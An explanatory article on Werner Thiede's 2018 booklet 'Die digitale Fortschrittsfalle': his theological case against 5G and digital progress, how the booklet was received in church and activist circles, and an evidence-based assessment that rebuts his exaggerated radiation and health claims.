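# Werner Thiede's "Die digitale Fortschrittsfalle": A Theologian's Case Against 5G and the Gigabit Society

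## What is the book, and how was it received?

*Die digitale Fortschrittsfalle* ("The Digital Progress Trap") is an 89-page booklet by the German Protestant theologian Werner Thiede. It appeared in 2018, some months before the German state auctioned frequencies for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. Thiede argues, as the subtitle indicates, that a "gigabit society" running on 5G faces setbacks in both freedom and health. He calls this predicament the progress trap, meaning that technical progress as a whole has become a danger that is hard to escape.

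### The author

Thiede, born in 1955, is a retired pastor of the Lutheran church in Bavaria and has been an adjunct professor of systematic theology at Erlangen since 2007. A biographical note from the EZW, the Protestant churches' office for questions of worldview, lists a doctorate in Munich in 1990, five years as a researcher at the EZW, a period at a Bayreuth institute for the study of contemporary religion, and in 2000 the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship. Germany's Protestant churches employ worldview specialists to examine sects, esoteric movements and other rivals to Christian belief, and Thiede's books of the 1990s deal with Scientology, occultism and reincarnation. He did not write about technology or health in the first half of his career. He later approached digitisation in much the same way as his earlier subjects, as a belief with its own promises.

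FAU's list of his work, *apl. Prof. Dr. Werner Thiede*, includes a 2011 article called "Technik-Gier" ("Greed for Technology") and a 2013 book whose subtitle refers to the dawn of a "technocratic substitute religion". In *Mythos Mobilfunk* (2012), the 302-page book that made him a critic of mobile phones in particular, Thiede argued that a myth had grown up around mobile telephony that encouraged enthusiastic use and played down or hushed up criticism. He wanted to "demythologise" it, a word theologians normally use of the Bible. He opens the first chapter with a 2011 Deutsche Telekom brochure that welcomed customers to "a new dimension", and asks whether the phone does not give its owner something like divine power. Another book, *Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel*, compared digitisation to the Tower of Babel. Its second edition ends with 95 theses, the number Luther wrote against indulgences.

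The 2018 booklet was a short, cheap and topical version of a case Thiede had been making for seven years, with 5G as the new element.

### The gigabit society and the 2019 auction

"Gigabit society" was official language before Thiede criticized it. The European Commission set out plans for a "European Gigabit Society" in September 2016, and Germany's governing parties promised in their 2018 coalition agreement to bring gigabit networks to the whole country by 2025. The phrase describes a society in which networks carrying about a billion bits per second connect homes, firms and devices. Much of that capacity was to come from underground optical fibre, while 5G would serve whatever moves or has no cable, such as phones, cars, factory machines and the sensors in meters and smoke detectors.

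Several differences between 5G and 4G bear on Thiede's complaint. 5G can use higher frequency bands. German 4G networks stopped at about 2.6 gigahertz, while the 2019 auction included a band from 3.4 to 3.7 gigahertz. Higher bands have room for more data, but their signals fade sooner and pass through walls less well, so operators need more transmitters. In busy places they can add small cells, which are low-power units on lamp posts or house walls that serve only the immediate surroundings. A conventional mast transmits across its whole sector. A steerable 5G antenna has many small elements, timed so that their waves reinforce one another in the direction of a particular user, and it can redirect the beam within milliseconds. 5G also shortens the delay between sending and receiving, from tens of milliseconds towards a design target of about one.

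People on opposite sides of the dispute described 5G in much the same way. In *5G*, the summary of a talk subtitled "Fake News vs. Naked Facts", the biologist Alexander Lerchl presented the technology as a more efficient use of the frequency bands and a very fast link for autonomous vehicles and industry. Citing Germany's environment ministry, Thiede listed higher bands, "intelligent" antennas and small cells, and saw these features as grounds for alarm.

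The 5G auction explains the booklet's timing. Kern, an interviewer for the campaign organisation diagnose:funk, introduced the booklet in *5G expansion* by saying that Germany would set the course in November 2018 for an auction the following March. Bidding opened in March 2019, and by June the operators had spent about 6.5 billion euros. Once companies have paid that much, a government can hardly tell them not to build, so anyone who wanted to stop 5G in Germany had a reason to speak in the autumn of 2018. The same thing had happened a generation earlier. Revermann (2002), in *Health and ecological aspects of mobile telecommunications and transmitters*, a summary for the Bundestag's technology assessment office, noted that a debate running since the early 1990s had become much more intense, and in part emotional, after the tender for third-generation licences.

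### What the booklet contains

Pad-verlag, a small press in Bergkamen in the Ruhr area, publishes Thiede's booklet and sells it for 6 euros. The press had also published Werner Meixner on the "smart dictatorship" in 2017 and Peter Hensinger on the smartphone as a personal Big Brother in 2018. A second edition of *Die digitale Fortschrittsfalle* followed in 2019.

The table of contents, which pad-verlag printed with an interview of its own, begins with an introduction on "cultural pessimists" and "enemies of progress". Three parts follow, each with three chapters and each with a title that turns progress into its opposite:

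- **Progress as regression.** The chapters of the first part deal with belief in progress and the "narcissistic society", with the advance of secularisation, and with humanity's future and the question of immortality.
- **Progress as a step back.** This is the part on radiation. Its title is a pun, roughly "when radiation protection goes on protecting the fiercest rays". One chapter concerns signs of health risks that Thiede calls ever clearer "and yet disputed", another the added exposure from 5G, and the last one cars, schools and households.
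- **Progress as a fall.** Here the subject is loss of autonomy: surveillance "as far as the brain scan", the possible rule of machines and robots, and human dignity. The subtitle, "on the way to self-incurred immaturity", reverses Kant's famous definition of enlightenment as humanity's way *out* of that condition.

In a closing chapter, Thiede asks whether rescue from the trap is still possible. According to the publisher's summary, he appeals to politicians to correct the course of digitisation while there is still time.

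The book's full text does not appear to be online, so anyone without a printed copy has to rely on the contents page, the summary, two interviews and a lecture. The lecture is by far the fullest of these sources. Thiede gave it on 22 February 2019 as a guest of the Freie Theologische Hochschule Gießen, an evangelical seminary, and it runs to some thirty printed pages, with 98 footnotes. In *Von der Fortschrittsambivalenz zur digitalen Fortschrittsfalle*, Thiede twice refers readers to the booklet, once on the charge of being an enemy of progress and once for more on 5G.

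The lecture is still a different text from the booklet. Thiede wrote it for theologians, and it is most useful as a guide to the booklet's first and third parts. Radiation has its own part in the booklet but is only one of the lecture's three examples of the trap, alongside surveillance and military AI. Thiede also kept revising the lecture after he gave it, since some footnotes cite web pages he consulted in late April and on 1 May 2019. In the publisher's interview, from before the European election of May 2019, he said an international appeal against 5G had more than 54,000 signatories, while the printed lecture gives over 83,000. Neither figure, nor his wording in either source, can be assumed to appear in the 2018 booklet.

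### Interviews, and a review of a different booklet

The earliest response on record is the diagnose:funk interview. The interviewer, Helmuth Kern, sat on a board of that organisation, according to the published version. He began by welcoming Thiede to the "phalanx" of 5G's critics and asked how his approach differed from that of the doctors and IT experts. Thiede answered that he argued mainly as a systematic theologian, which is where his expertise lies. He said he took up the critics' medical and technical arguments but put them in a theological and philosophical frame, and he thought the idea of progress especially suitable for this. When Kern asked whether he was an "enemy of progress", Thiede called this a polemical term used by those driving digitisation. He was most critical of the Christian Democratic parties, which he thought were pushing digitisation when a Christian view of humanity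 should have made them hesitate.

A Swiss safety magazine then republished the opening of the interview without adding its own assessment of the booklet. In the English version, apparently a machine translation, diagnose:funk's board appears as the "Diagnostic Radio Board".

The first opinion was not independent either. In *Kommunen ohne 5G* (2020), diagnose:funk describes itself as an independent environmental and consumer group for protection against electromagnetic radiation, but Thiede already had ties to its circle. An allied association, the Kompetenzinitiative, published the physician Karl Hecht's brochure *Health Implications of Long-term Exposure to Electrosmog*. Its front matter lists Thiede on the advisory board and a co-president of diagnose:funk among the partners. In the Gießen lecture, Thiede quotes Hecht on the dangers of 5G and diagnose:funk's chairman, Jörn Gutbier, on those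 who deride critics of 5G. None of this is improper, but it means the interview was between allies.

In the second interview, *Tolle Welt oder Horrorwelt*, Rath-Sangkhakorn questioned Thiede on behalf of the publisher, pad-verlag. Labournet, a German website for left-wing trade unionists, published it. The main occasion was a sequel, *Digitalisierung als Weltanschauung* ("Digitisation as a Worldview"), an 85-page book priced at 6 euros. In successive chapters, Thiede asks whether digitisation is an ideology, a revolution, a totalitarianism and a "new religion". A few of the interview questions are challenging, such as whether the risks are proven at all and whether the Christian view of humanity might be old-fashioned. Others are leading, such as when the population will wake up and resist. He used the same format for other critics. In *Interview mit Dr. Werner Meixner*, Rath-Sangkhakorn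 (2018) questioned another pad-verlag author under the heading "Do you want total digitisation?", an echo of Goebbels's "total war" speech.

The one related scholarly review is of the sequel, though it is easily mistaken for a review of this booklet. Hans Schwarz (2023), a Lutheran theologian at Regensburg, wrote it for *Umwelt – Medizin – Gesellschaft*, an environmental medicine journal for which Thiede has also written. The Universität Regensburg bibliography credits Schwarz with a chapter in a volume on Karl Barth that Thiede edited in 2018, and with reviews of nine Thiede titles between 2015 and 2024. *Die digitale Fortschrittsfalle* is not among the nine. Its small format cannot be the whole reason, because Schwarz reviewed a later pad-verlag booklet in a journal for Protestant clergy.

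A web search found no independent review of the booklet in theological journals, church media or the general press, though there may be one in a newspaper archive or a diocesan weekly. The lack of reviews does not show that readers disliked the booklet or that it had few readers. The second edition suggests some demand, but without print-run figures it is impossible to say how much.

Thiede had no trouble getting published on the subject. In December 2018 the Protestant monthly *Zeitzeichen* published *Unerbittliche Bestrahlung* ("Relentless Irradiation") (Thiede, 2018), which asked whether 5G was coming despite experts' warnings about cancer. Little more than a year later a leading theological review journal published *Digitalisierungsrisiken und Fortschrittsglaube* (Thiede, 2020), his survey of more than 60 books critical of digitisation. Church editors evidently took him seriously as a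 contributor, whatever they thought of this booklet.

### The German quarrel over 5G

Thiede opposed the expansion of mobile networks, but in the autumn of 2018 many Germans were annoyed that their reception was poor. In *5G, ojemine*, published in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, the satirist Leo Fischer (2018) predicted that 5G would arrive years late, fail on trains and be slowed by a monthly data cap. He also mocked the ministries for saying that not every milk churn needed a 5G connection. The health dispute developed alongside these complaints about coverage. The federal transport ministry (BMVI) later listed the questions citizens raised once operators had begun building. They asked what 5G was good for, who was looking after safety, and when their own region would get decent reception.

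Doubts about safety reached the national press during the run-up to the auction. On 13 January 2019 the Berlin daily Tagesspiegel reported that a database at Aachen listed more than 2,000 studies on the subject and that the scientists involved were still deeply divided over what they showed. In his lecture, Thiede called the article very well researched.

By the end of that year the argument had reached town halls. At a residents' meeting in Freiburg, Gutbier (2019), in *Einwohnerversammlung gegen 5G in Freiburg am 13.11.2019*, began by saying that authorities and scientists around the world draw on the same studies and come to opposite conclusions. He then quoted the federal government as having no concerns at all about health and the planned 5G network. A few months later diagnose:funk addressed its fifteen answers on 5G to citizens, councillors and mayors. Its title included the question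 of whether a town without 5G would be "left behind by progress", which is very close to the charge Thiede had set out to answer. Churches also had a stake, because they owned steeples where antennas could be installed. Years earlier, the editors of Hecht's brochure had complained that official research was helping to persuade parishes that these antennas were safe as well as profitable.

The government responded with a dialogue campaign called "Deutschland spricht über 5G" ("Germany talks about 5G"), which grew out of its mobile strategy of November 2019, the month of the Freiburg meeting. The transport ministry led the campaign, and the environment ministry and the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) took part. The BfS also commissioned research on the conflict over 5G itself. For BfS (2022), researchers conducted interviews and collected material from national and regional newspapers,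 radio, television and social networks. They counted how often themes came up and analysed the stories people told about 5G. A further report, BfS (2024), covers workshops for citizens and how to run them.

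## Why does Thiede call digital progress a trap?

Thiede calls digital progress a trap because he thinks the drawbacks of progress have developed a momentum of their own since the 19th century. This goes further than the common view that progress has both benefits and drawbacks. He opens his Gießen lecture with a speech from 1886, in which the inventor and industrialist Werner von Siemens told an assembly of scientists and doctors that research would make people better, happier and more content with their lot. In the same speech, Siemens had to answer critics who expected machines to take away work and leave the remaining workers less free.

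The term "progress trap" is older than Thiede's book. In a footnote, he quotes "In der Fortschrittsfalle" ("In the Progress Trap"), a 2002 essay by the psychiatrist Klaus Dörner in the medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*. Dörner thought health had become an endless pursuit of vitality in which nobody is ever allowed to feel vital enough. In English, the Canadian writer Ronald Wright made the term familiar in 2004 with the example of Stone Age hunters. Learning to kill two mammoths instead of one was progress, but hunters who drove whole herds over cliffs soon had nothing left to hunt. In Wright's trap, success uses up the thing it depends on. Thiede's mechanism is harder to pin down because his argument starts from theology.

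### Endless progress in a finite world

The lecture gives the reasoning that connects the chapters of the booklet's first part. Thiede argues that the Bible does not describe history as a steady ascent. It describes ups and downs in which God brings about the upward turns, and earthly history ends in catastrophe. He says a fixed belief in progress arose only in modern times, when people transferred their hope for God's kingdom to a future they would make themselves. Thiede cites the philosopher Karl Löwith for this account, which is contested. Hans Blumenberg objected in the 1960s that Christians expected an event to break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress extrapolate from what is already happening within history.

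Philosophers then removed the end point of progress. Thiede names Hobbes, Leibniz and Christian Wolff, who equated the highest good with advancing to ever further goals, and the Romantics, who spoke of "infinite" progress. His source for this is a Wikipedia article. He considers decisive an objection from the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who thought that modern science and technology transfer infinity, a property of God, to the world. Thiede concludes that the idea of progress contains a miscalculation. Because the world and everything in it are finite, he argues, no technical development can rise forever, and promises of salvation that assume otherwise are hollow.

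This argument works against anyone who believes in literally endless progress. But it doesn't establish when progress will end, and the sun has billions of years left. Thiede does not call hospitals or sewers traps, though they are finite too. The politicians who promised gigabit networks by 2025 had a coverage target in mind, and that target does not depend on progress being endless.

Thiede's point is stronger when applied to attitudes. He argues that people who are optimistic from experience can change their minds when experience turns bad, but people who are optimistic on principle cannot and must treat pessimists as heretics. He hears the second kind of optimism in Dorothee Bär, then the minister for digital affairs, who said she was fed up with worriers, and in a slogan of the Free Democrats, "Digitalisierung first, Bedenken second" ("digitisation first, misgivings second"). Both quotations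 show impatience with objections, but they are weak evidence that the speakers would have ignored solid proof of harm.

### Immortality on a hard disk

People who believe in endless progress still have to die. Thiede draws on Freud, who held that the unconscious does not believe in its own death, and on Ernest Becker, who traced all culture to the need to cope with the fear of dying. As religion declines, people lose practice in thinking beyond death, and those who control more and more through technology find it hardest to accept death, the one thing they cannot control. Some in Silicon Valley therefore hope to record a person's mind, store it on hard disks and revive it as an avatar, and Thiede mentions a target date about 25 years off.

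Thiede gives two reasons why this would not be immortality, even if it worked. The first is that the avatar would be a replica, and a replica of a person is not that person. He credits the novelist Stanisław Lem with having shown this decades ago in a text about a resurrection machine. The second is that the machines will perish, as will the planet, the galaxy and probably the universe. The argument about replicas is serious, but philosophers who think a person is a continuing pattern of memory and character would reject it. The argument about perishing machines only rules out living forever, so it need not trouble someone who would settle for another thousand years. Thiede's own view rests on faith, because he believes only God can defeat death.

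The promise of immortality is a main reason why Thiede calls digitisation a substitute religion, meaning a secular belief that offers what religion offers. He had this idea well before 5G. In *Mythos Mobilfunk*, he collected advertising such as a supermarket's "Karte rein, glücklich sein!" ("Card in, be happy!") and noted that some customers called the iPhone the "Jesus phone". He gave stronger examples in 2019 in the *Korrespondenzblatt* of the Pfarrer- und Pfarrerinnenverein, the association of Bavaria's Lutheran clergy. One was the robotics expert Anthony Levandowski, who had founded a church that venerates an artificial intelligence as a deity. Thiede also quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that many heads of large technology firms follow a new religion in which AI will rule the world and human minds will live on in the network.

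The label fits these people much better than it fits a commuter with a rail ticket on her phone. Thiede tries to extend it to ordinary users by treating trust in technology as redirected trust in God, which he finds even in the EKD, the federation of Germany's main Protestant regional churches. His example is a sentence from its synod about trusting in God's guidance "also in the digital society". But the synod was professing trust in God, and if that is evidence of a digital religion, it is hard to think of a church statement that would be evidence against one.

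Thiede also argues that belief in progress feeds narcissism. In the lecture, he describes narcissism as the wish to redeem oneself through constant self-optimisation instead of accepting life as an imperfect creature, and he interprets it as a heightened form of sin. A theological diagnosis doesn't need measurements, but without them Thiede's isn't evidence that smartphones have made Germans vainer. The booklet also links progress to secularisation, but German churches were losing members long before most people had a mobile phone, so digitisation can at most have sped up an older process.

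### The early warners

In the lecture, Thiede defends the "cultural pessimists" by pointing to what they foresaw, starting with Nietzsche. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche mocked a science that admits only counting, calculating, weighing, seeing and touching, and suspected that it was one of the stupidest ways to interpret the world. Thiede sees him as a "digital prophet" because computers reduce everything to what they can count. He also quotes Nietzsche's remark that people in an accelerated age judge like travellers who know a country only from the train, and regard an independent and cautious attitude as almost a kind of madness. Thiede reads this as a prediction that precaution against hazards would one day seem mad, but Nietzsche was writing about taking care and time to form a judgement, so Thiede supplies part of the prediction himself. In a footnote, he also presents the adventure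 novelist Karl May as a prophet.

Thiede gives two sentences to Martin Heidegger, who feared that the *Gestell*, his word for a technical order in which everything appears as stock to be used, could threaten human beings in their essence. Thiede discusses Hanns Lilje at much greater length. Lilje, a Lutheran bishop, wrote in 1956 of an almost uncanny inevitability in technical development. He denied that technology was neutral and called its possibilities demonic, meaning that an originally good purpose turns into its opposite. This idea is very close to the progress trap. But Lilje also thought that technology had good effects as well as evil ones, and that much depended on whether people of faith could overcome the demonic element and lead technology to a new ethos.

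In 1969 the philosopher Georg Picht observed that most scientists thought people should make whatever they can make, and reacted to any doubt about this as believers react to blasphemy. He worried that science was escaping both political control and its own control.

Thiede says that much of what people feared in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries has since happened, and two world wars and a changing climate are real examples. But he does not count the fears that did not come true. Siemens's critics expected machine industry to reduce the opportunities for work, yet far more people have jobs in Germany today than in 1886. Warnings chosen in hindsight can show that pessimists deserve a hearing, but not how often they are right.

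### Need, luxury and the ban on offsetting

In the lecture, Thiede says progress becomes harmful when technology stops relieving practical hardship and begins to provide luxuries, such as the smart home and smart traffic. He does not explain why the harm should begin there, beyond mentioning "complex causes". In the interview with Rath-Sangkhakorn, he applied the idea to 5G, which in his view hardly relieves any nuisance and mostly brings luxuries such as self-driving cars. He conceded that fast connections might be easier to justify in factories.

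Telemedicine shows how hard this line is to draw. In *Mythos Mobilfunk*, Thiede himself listed medical advice and even treatment by mobile connection among the phone's attractions, alongside rail tickets and price comparisons. A video consultation relieves hardship for a patient two hours from the nearest specialist, but the same network carries films to the house next door. A self-driving car may be a luxury for someone who drives well but a necessity for someone who is blind. Needs also change with circumstances. Many people would have called a video call a luxury in 2018, but during the pandemic, according to the EKD's *Freiheit digital* (2021), a memorandum on digital ethics, screens let people see friends and relatives they could not visit and helped to keep work and lessons going.

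Thiede does not always rely on the distinction. He wrote in the clergy's journal, about the proposal to bring 5G to every milk tank, that farmers should make do with 4G because neither economic advantages nor animal welfare justify a growing health risk for the whole population. Animal welfare is hardly a luxury, so he rejects it as a justification on a different principle, that such benefits cannot offset a risk to people's health.

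In the 2019 lecture, Thiede rejects the question companies like to ask, whether the opportunities of digitisation are greater than its risks. He argues that the harms include the loss of basic rights, and that nobody may weigh these against advantages, however large. He had been more cautious in *Digitale Revolution und Kirche*, a 2015 radio talk, where he accepted the question and said only that nobody could predict with certainty whether the opportunities really were greater.

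The ban protects something important, since a state that could torture people for the sake of economic growth would have no real basic rights. But few rights are absolute in this way. German law does not allow human dignity to be weighed against other interests, but parliament may restrict even the right to bodily integrity by statute, and courts then examine whether the restriction is proportionate. The ban also presupposes that someone is violating a right, which is disputed in the case of radiation. If possible harm were enough, no authority could license even a bus route. Thiede himself weighs benefit against risk when he tells Rath-Sangkhakorn that the benefit of 5G is out of all proportion to the health risk. His complaint about luxury also requires weighing, because if benefits may not count, it makes no difference whether they are luxuries.

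### Is there a way out?

The publisher's summary, printed with Rath-Sangkhakorn's interview, also says that unenlightened belief in progress leads "notgedrungen" (of necessity) into catastrophe. This seems to conflict with Thiede's appeal to politicians, but the two are consistent if catastrophe is inevitable only while people hold that belief, and they can give it up. The summary supports this reading, since it criticises those who push digitisation for acting as though they were obeying a law of nature.

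The lecture is harder to reconcile with the appeal. In it, Thiede calls the trap inescapable, states as a basic law of endless progress that whatever can be made will be made, and says that the bishops now warning about AI have probably come far too late. In the interview he takes a position somewhere in between. He replies to those who, like the philosopher Richard David Precht, say that people can still decide against the logic of Silicon Valley that citizens' freedom to decide is disappearing month by month. A shrinking chance of escape is a coherent idea, and it gives politicians a reason to hurry. It is also a claim about politics that evidence could refute, unlike the claim that the trap is inescapable.

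The law that whatever can be made will be made is false as stated. Scheidler points out in *Der digitalisierte Mensch* that people could technically communicate over long distances without buying a new pocket computer every second year, yet they buy one anyway. He looks for the reason in the way society works, because he doesn't believe technology has a mysterious urge to develop itself. Scheidler also criticizes the digital world, but he thinks a different economy would produce different technology, so politicians can change something. Thiede partly agrees, because he also blames the power of corporations.

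### The dispute with the EKD

The main theological alternative to Thiede's view comes from his own church, the EKD. In November 2014 its synod, the church's parliament, met in Dresden to discuss the digital society. The foreword to the EKD (2019) reader on that meeting quotes the synod's central declaration that Christians can shape the development in freedom and are not at its mercy. The synod named human welfare and a free and just society as its standard.

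On 14 November 2018, the synod in Würzburg approved 2.2 million euros, about one per cent of the EKD's ordinary spending for 2019, for a project called "Church in Digital Change". The resolution, in the official gazette EKD (2018), provides for a permanent digital unit, an innovation fund with a quick and simple decision process, a website for finding churches and services, a pool of media for staff and better administrative IT. It also creates a three-year post for theological and ethical reflection on digitisation.

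In the lecture, Thiede accused this synod of fitting the church into the digital revolution far too willingly, and called on the church to act as a watchman. The resolution partly supports his charge. Five of its six measures are about using digital technology, and none expresses a reservation about it. He made the same charge against the Bavarian church in the pastors' journal, where he demanded resistance to surveillance, addiction and excessive radiation and asked whether the church should not support an "analogue counter-revolution". He objected to free wireless internet from church towers and to Bless U-2, a robot that gave blessings in Wittenberg during the Reformation anniversary of 2017. He wrote that only persons who relate to God and can love are able to bless. But in the same article he called a blanket rejection of digital technology as mistaken as blanket approval, and named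 better communication as a real advantage. There he objects to what he calls "digital revolution 2.0", the phase just beginning, rather than to progress as a whole.

Thiede was also unhappy with his fellow theologians. In the first of two long surveys for the journal *Theologische Rundschau*, he found that theological critics of digitisation often asked outdated or badly framed questions. In the second, *Riskante digitale Transformation* (2022), he included theological books that he considered more or less uncritical. He was surprised that government policymakers had almost disdainfully ignored so many critical publications. But he had chosen the books in the first survey because they were critical, so their number doesn't show how informed opinion was divided.

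The EKD gave a fuller answer in April 2021 with *Freiheit digital*, which works through the Ten Commandments as rules for preserving a freedom God has already given. It denies that digitisation is a single thing and argues for judging each application separately. It welcomes gains in freedom, but also describes how authoritarian states can register every citizen, how much social power the platform companies hold, and how little couriers and carers often earn. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the bishop who signed the preface, had complained in 2018 that enthusiasts for progress rarely mention the harm done to others, a remark Thiede quotes with approval.

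This method can handle both telemedicine and surveillance, which a verdict on progress as a whole cannot. It is weaker where harm builds up over many decisions. A tenant may accept a radio-linked heat meter, then a networked smoke detector, then an app for the front door, each for a sensible reason, and find that she can no longer live there without sending out data all day. Thiede's image of a trap describes that situation well without relying on ideas of infinity or immortality.

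## Does 5G endanger health, as the book says?

Judging by the contents page, Thiede claims in the booklet's second part that the signs of harm from radiation are growing clearer, that 5G adds to people's exposure, and that cars, schools and homes are affected too. By late 2026, it was clear that 5G can raise exposure in some places, though by far less than he suggested in 2019. The evidence on health has not grown clearer in the way he expected. Studies of people have become more reassuring since 2011, while researchers still disagree about the studies of rats.

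Phones, masts and wireless routers use radiofrequency fields to carry signals. These fields lack the energy to break chemical bonds, so they cannot damage DNA the way X-rays do. Strong fields heat tissue, but the dispute is about non-thermal effects, meaning biological effects that heating does not cause.

### A hundred times the data, a hundred times the radiation?

After the booklet appeared, Thiede said in the interview with Rath-Sangkhakorn that data moving a hundred times faster would probably bring "perhaps" a hundred times more radiation in the street and in some houses. He said much the same in his Gießen lecture. He gave no calculation in either place, and the lecture's footnote cites only the physician Karl Hecht's phrase about an "enormous" radiation load.

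Data rate and power are not linked in this way. Claude Shannon's formula of 1948 gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data without errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With a ratio of 100, a band 20 megahertz wide can carry about 133 megabits per second. If an operator spreads the same total power over 100 megahertz, the wider band lets in five times as much noise and the ratio falls to 20, but the capacity more than triples, to about 439 megabits per second. If the operator keeps the narrow band and transmits with a hundred times the power, the capacity only doubles, to about 266 megabits per second.

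Operators can raise the power along with the bandwidth. Five times the bandwidth with five times the power carries five times the data, and in that case Thiede's proportion holds. But increasing the data a hundredfold this way, starting from 20 megahertz, would take 2,000 megahertz. The main new band in the German auction was 300 megahertz wide, to be divided among several companies. Much of the gain in speed has to come from other changes, such as antennas that send several streams of data at once.

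Even if Thiede were right about the hundredfold increase, the result would be well within the law. Power density, the radio power passing through a given area, depends on the strength of the electric field:

S = E²/377

S is in watts per square metre, E is in volts per metre, and 377 ohms is a constant for empty space. On a street where the field is 0.5 volts per metre, the power density is about 0.0007 watts per square metre. If the power density rose a hundredfold, to 0.066 watts per square metre, the field would rise only tenfold, to 5 volts per metre, because power density is proportional to the square of the field. That would be less than 1 per cent of the German public exposure limit at the frequencies of the new band, which is 10 watts per square metre. At 800 megahertz, where the limit is about 4 watts per square metre, it would be less than 2 per cent.

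The same figures refute Hecht's most dramatic warning. Thiede quotes him as predicting that 5G will warm the Earth's envelope and cause a "gentle grilling" of people, animals and plants. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, roughly 15,000 times the radio exposure on the street after the hypothetical hundredfold increase.

Thiede adds that the signatories of the international 5G appeal agree entirely with Hecht. In the passages he quotes, they predict lasting damage to every ecosystem on Earth, which no insect or plant will be able to escape, but they don't mention warming. They also expect about 200 billion transmitting objects by 2020, while industry analysts' counts for that year were closer to 20 billion. The signatories include doctors and scientists, but anyone could sign, so the number of signatures is a measure of public worry and weak evidence about the risk.

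### Exposure on the street, in the car and at school

Thiede had better support for his smaller claim that exposure would rise. In the lecture he quotes a mobile communications report in which the federal government expected digitisation to increase wireless communication greatly and lead to "a higher overall exposure of the population".

Germany's Commission on Radiological Protection (SSK) said in *Elektromagnetische Felder des Mobilfunks im Zuge des aktuellen 5G-Netzausbaus* (2021) that fields from masts will increase wherever reception is poor or the network is short of capacity, as they would with any other technology. Steerable antennas can raise the maximum field inside a beam and lower the field elsewhere. But most people get most of their exposure from their own phone, which transmits close to the body and uses less power when reception is good. A new mast can therefore reduce a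 phone user's total exposure.

That is little comfort to people who have no phone. Their only exposure is from the mast, which they did not choose, and Thiede's complaint is strongest for them.

The epidemiologist Martin Röösli said in October 2026 that 5G had not increased exposure in Switzerland. In Corriere del Ticino's *Il 5G non ha aumentato l'esposizione all'elettromagnetismo* (2026), he said that measured levels were far below the limits and that how people use their phones matters most. Switzerland has stricter rules for masts than Germany, so the result does not automatically apply to Germany. Röösli also belonged to the SSK's working group on 5G, so his view is not a fully independent check on the commission's. In 2021, two years after the rollout began, the SSK itself wanted a database of reliable figures on average and maximum exposure from 5G.

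In cars and homes, too, distance and reception matter more than the number of devices. A phone inside a metal car body may need more power to reach the mast, whereas a radio-linked heat meter sends brief, weak signals from the wall. Thiede objects to such meters and to networked smoke detectors because, he says, they cover people's most private rooms with "electrosmog". His objection is reasonable as a complaint about consent, but as a health warning it equates the meter with a phone held to the ear, which exposes its user to far more radiation.

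Schools raise the question of whether children are more vulnerable. EHN's *European Union study finds children absorb more wireless radiation than adults* (2026) reports on 550 computer simulations at 15 frequencies. Below 6 gigahertz, where German 5G networks operate, models of children's bodies absorbed more radiation than models of adults. More absorption means a smaller safety margin, but a child exposed at 1 per cent of the limit would still have most of that margin even after absorbing twice as much as an adult. The simulations cannot show whether the absorbed energy is harmful.

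### Do the limits guard only against heat?

Critics of the limits say that staying below them proves little, because they protect only against heating. Experts did derive the limits from heating. They took the absorption rate at which an animal's body begins to warm noticeably, about 4 watts per kilogram, and divided it by 50 to get 0.08 watts per kilogram for the general public. If weak fields cause harm in some other way, this margin may not protect against it.

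This criticism comes from James Lin, a bioengineer and former member of ICNIRP, the private expert commission whose guidelines Germany follows. In *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation*, Lin accuses some reviewers working for the World Health Organization (WHO) of being firmly convinced that there is "nothing but heat to worry about". *Commentary: Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure* replies that the reviewers did consider non-thermal effects, but that most of the studies were too poor to support firm conclusions. This is a fair defence, though it also concedes that much of the research is bad.

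The best-known proposal for a non-thermal mechanism comes from the American biochemist Martin Pall, who thinks that weak fields open calcium channels in cell membranes. Physicists object that these fields alternate too fast and produce too little voltage across the membrane to open the channels. Thiede mentions Pall only in the lecture's footnotes, once for the claim that 5G is more intensively pulsed. The SSK found no fundamental difference in signal structure between Germany's 5G and 4G networks, but it listed as unresolved whether the form of a signal affects the body or only the amount of energy absorbed does.

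Thiede told Rath-Sangkhakorn that "some studies" show critical effects from 5G, and such studies exist. *Physiological and health-related effects of 5G-relevant radiofrequency fields*, a systematic review, covers 100 animal experiments and seven controlled experiments on people at 3 to 30 gigahertz, most of which reported an effect. But the reviewers judged 57 of the 107 at high risk of bias and only eleven at low risk, and the weaker studies were more likely to report effects. For most topics, they thought the data inadequate for any conclusion. They found moderate evidence that, in mice, exposure below the limits changes the release of cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins.

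Cell experiments are no more decisive. In 2025 Alexander Lerchl, the biologist who had defended 5G against "fake news", and his colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* on human skin cells exposed to fields of 27 and 40.5 gigahertz for up to two days. They found no change in gene activity or in the chemical marks that regulate it, at up to ten times the permitted power density. German 5G networks do not yet rely on such high frequencies, so the experiment is more relevant to future networks than to current ones. According to the radiation protection office BfS, a review of possible cancer mechanisms for radiofrequency fields in general found very mixed results of varying quality and called for the few significant findings from good studies to be repeated.

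### Cancer in people

When Thiede wrote the booklet, critics of mobile phones could cite a well-known 2011 warning from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, which classified radiofrequency fields as "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B). Some studies had found more gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and more acoustic neuromas, benign tumours of the nerve between ear and brain, among heavy or long-term phone users. IARC called the evidence limited in both people and animals, and its categories rank the strength of the evidence rather than the size of any risk.

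The WHO later commissioned a new review of the human studies, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (2024). Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues screened 5,060 articles and included 63, published between 1994 and 2022 with participants from 22 countries. They pooled studies that compared exposed people with those who had little or no exposure. A relative risk of 1 means no difference between the groups, and the interval shows the range of values compatible with the data. The figures below come from the BfS's *Spotlight on "The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk"* (2025).

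| Source of exposure | Tumour | Relative risk (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | Glioma | 1.01 (0.89–1.13) | Moderate |
| Mobile phone | Acoustic neuroma | 1.03 (0.85–1.24) | Moderate |
| Mobile phone | Brain tumours in children | 1.06 (0.74–1.51) | Moderate |
| Masts and broadcast transmitters | Brain tumours in children | 0.97 (0.73–1.29) | Low |
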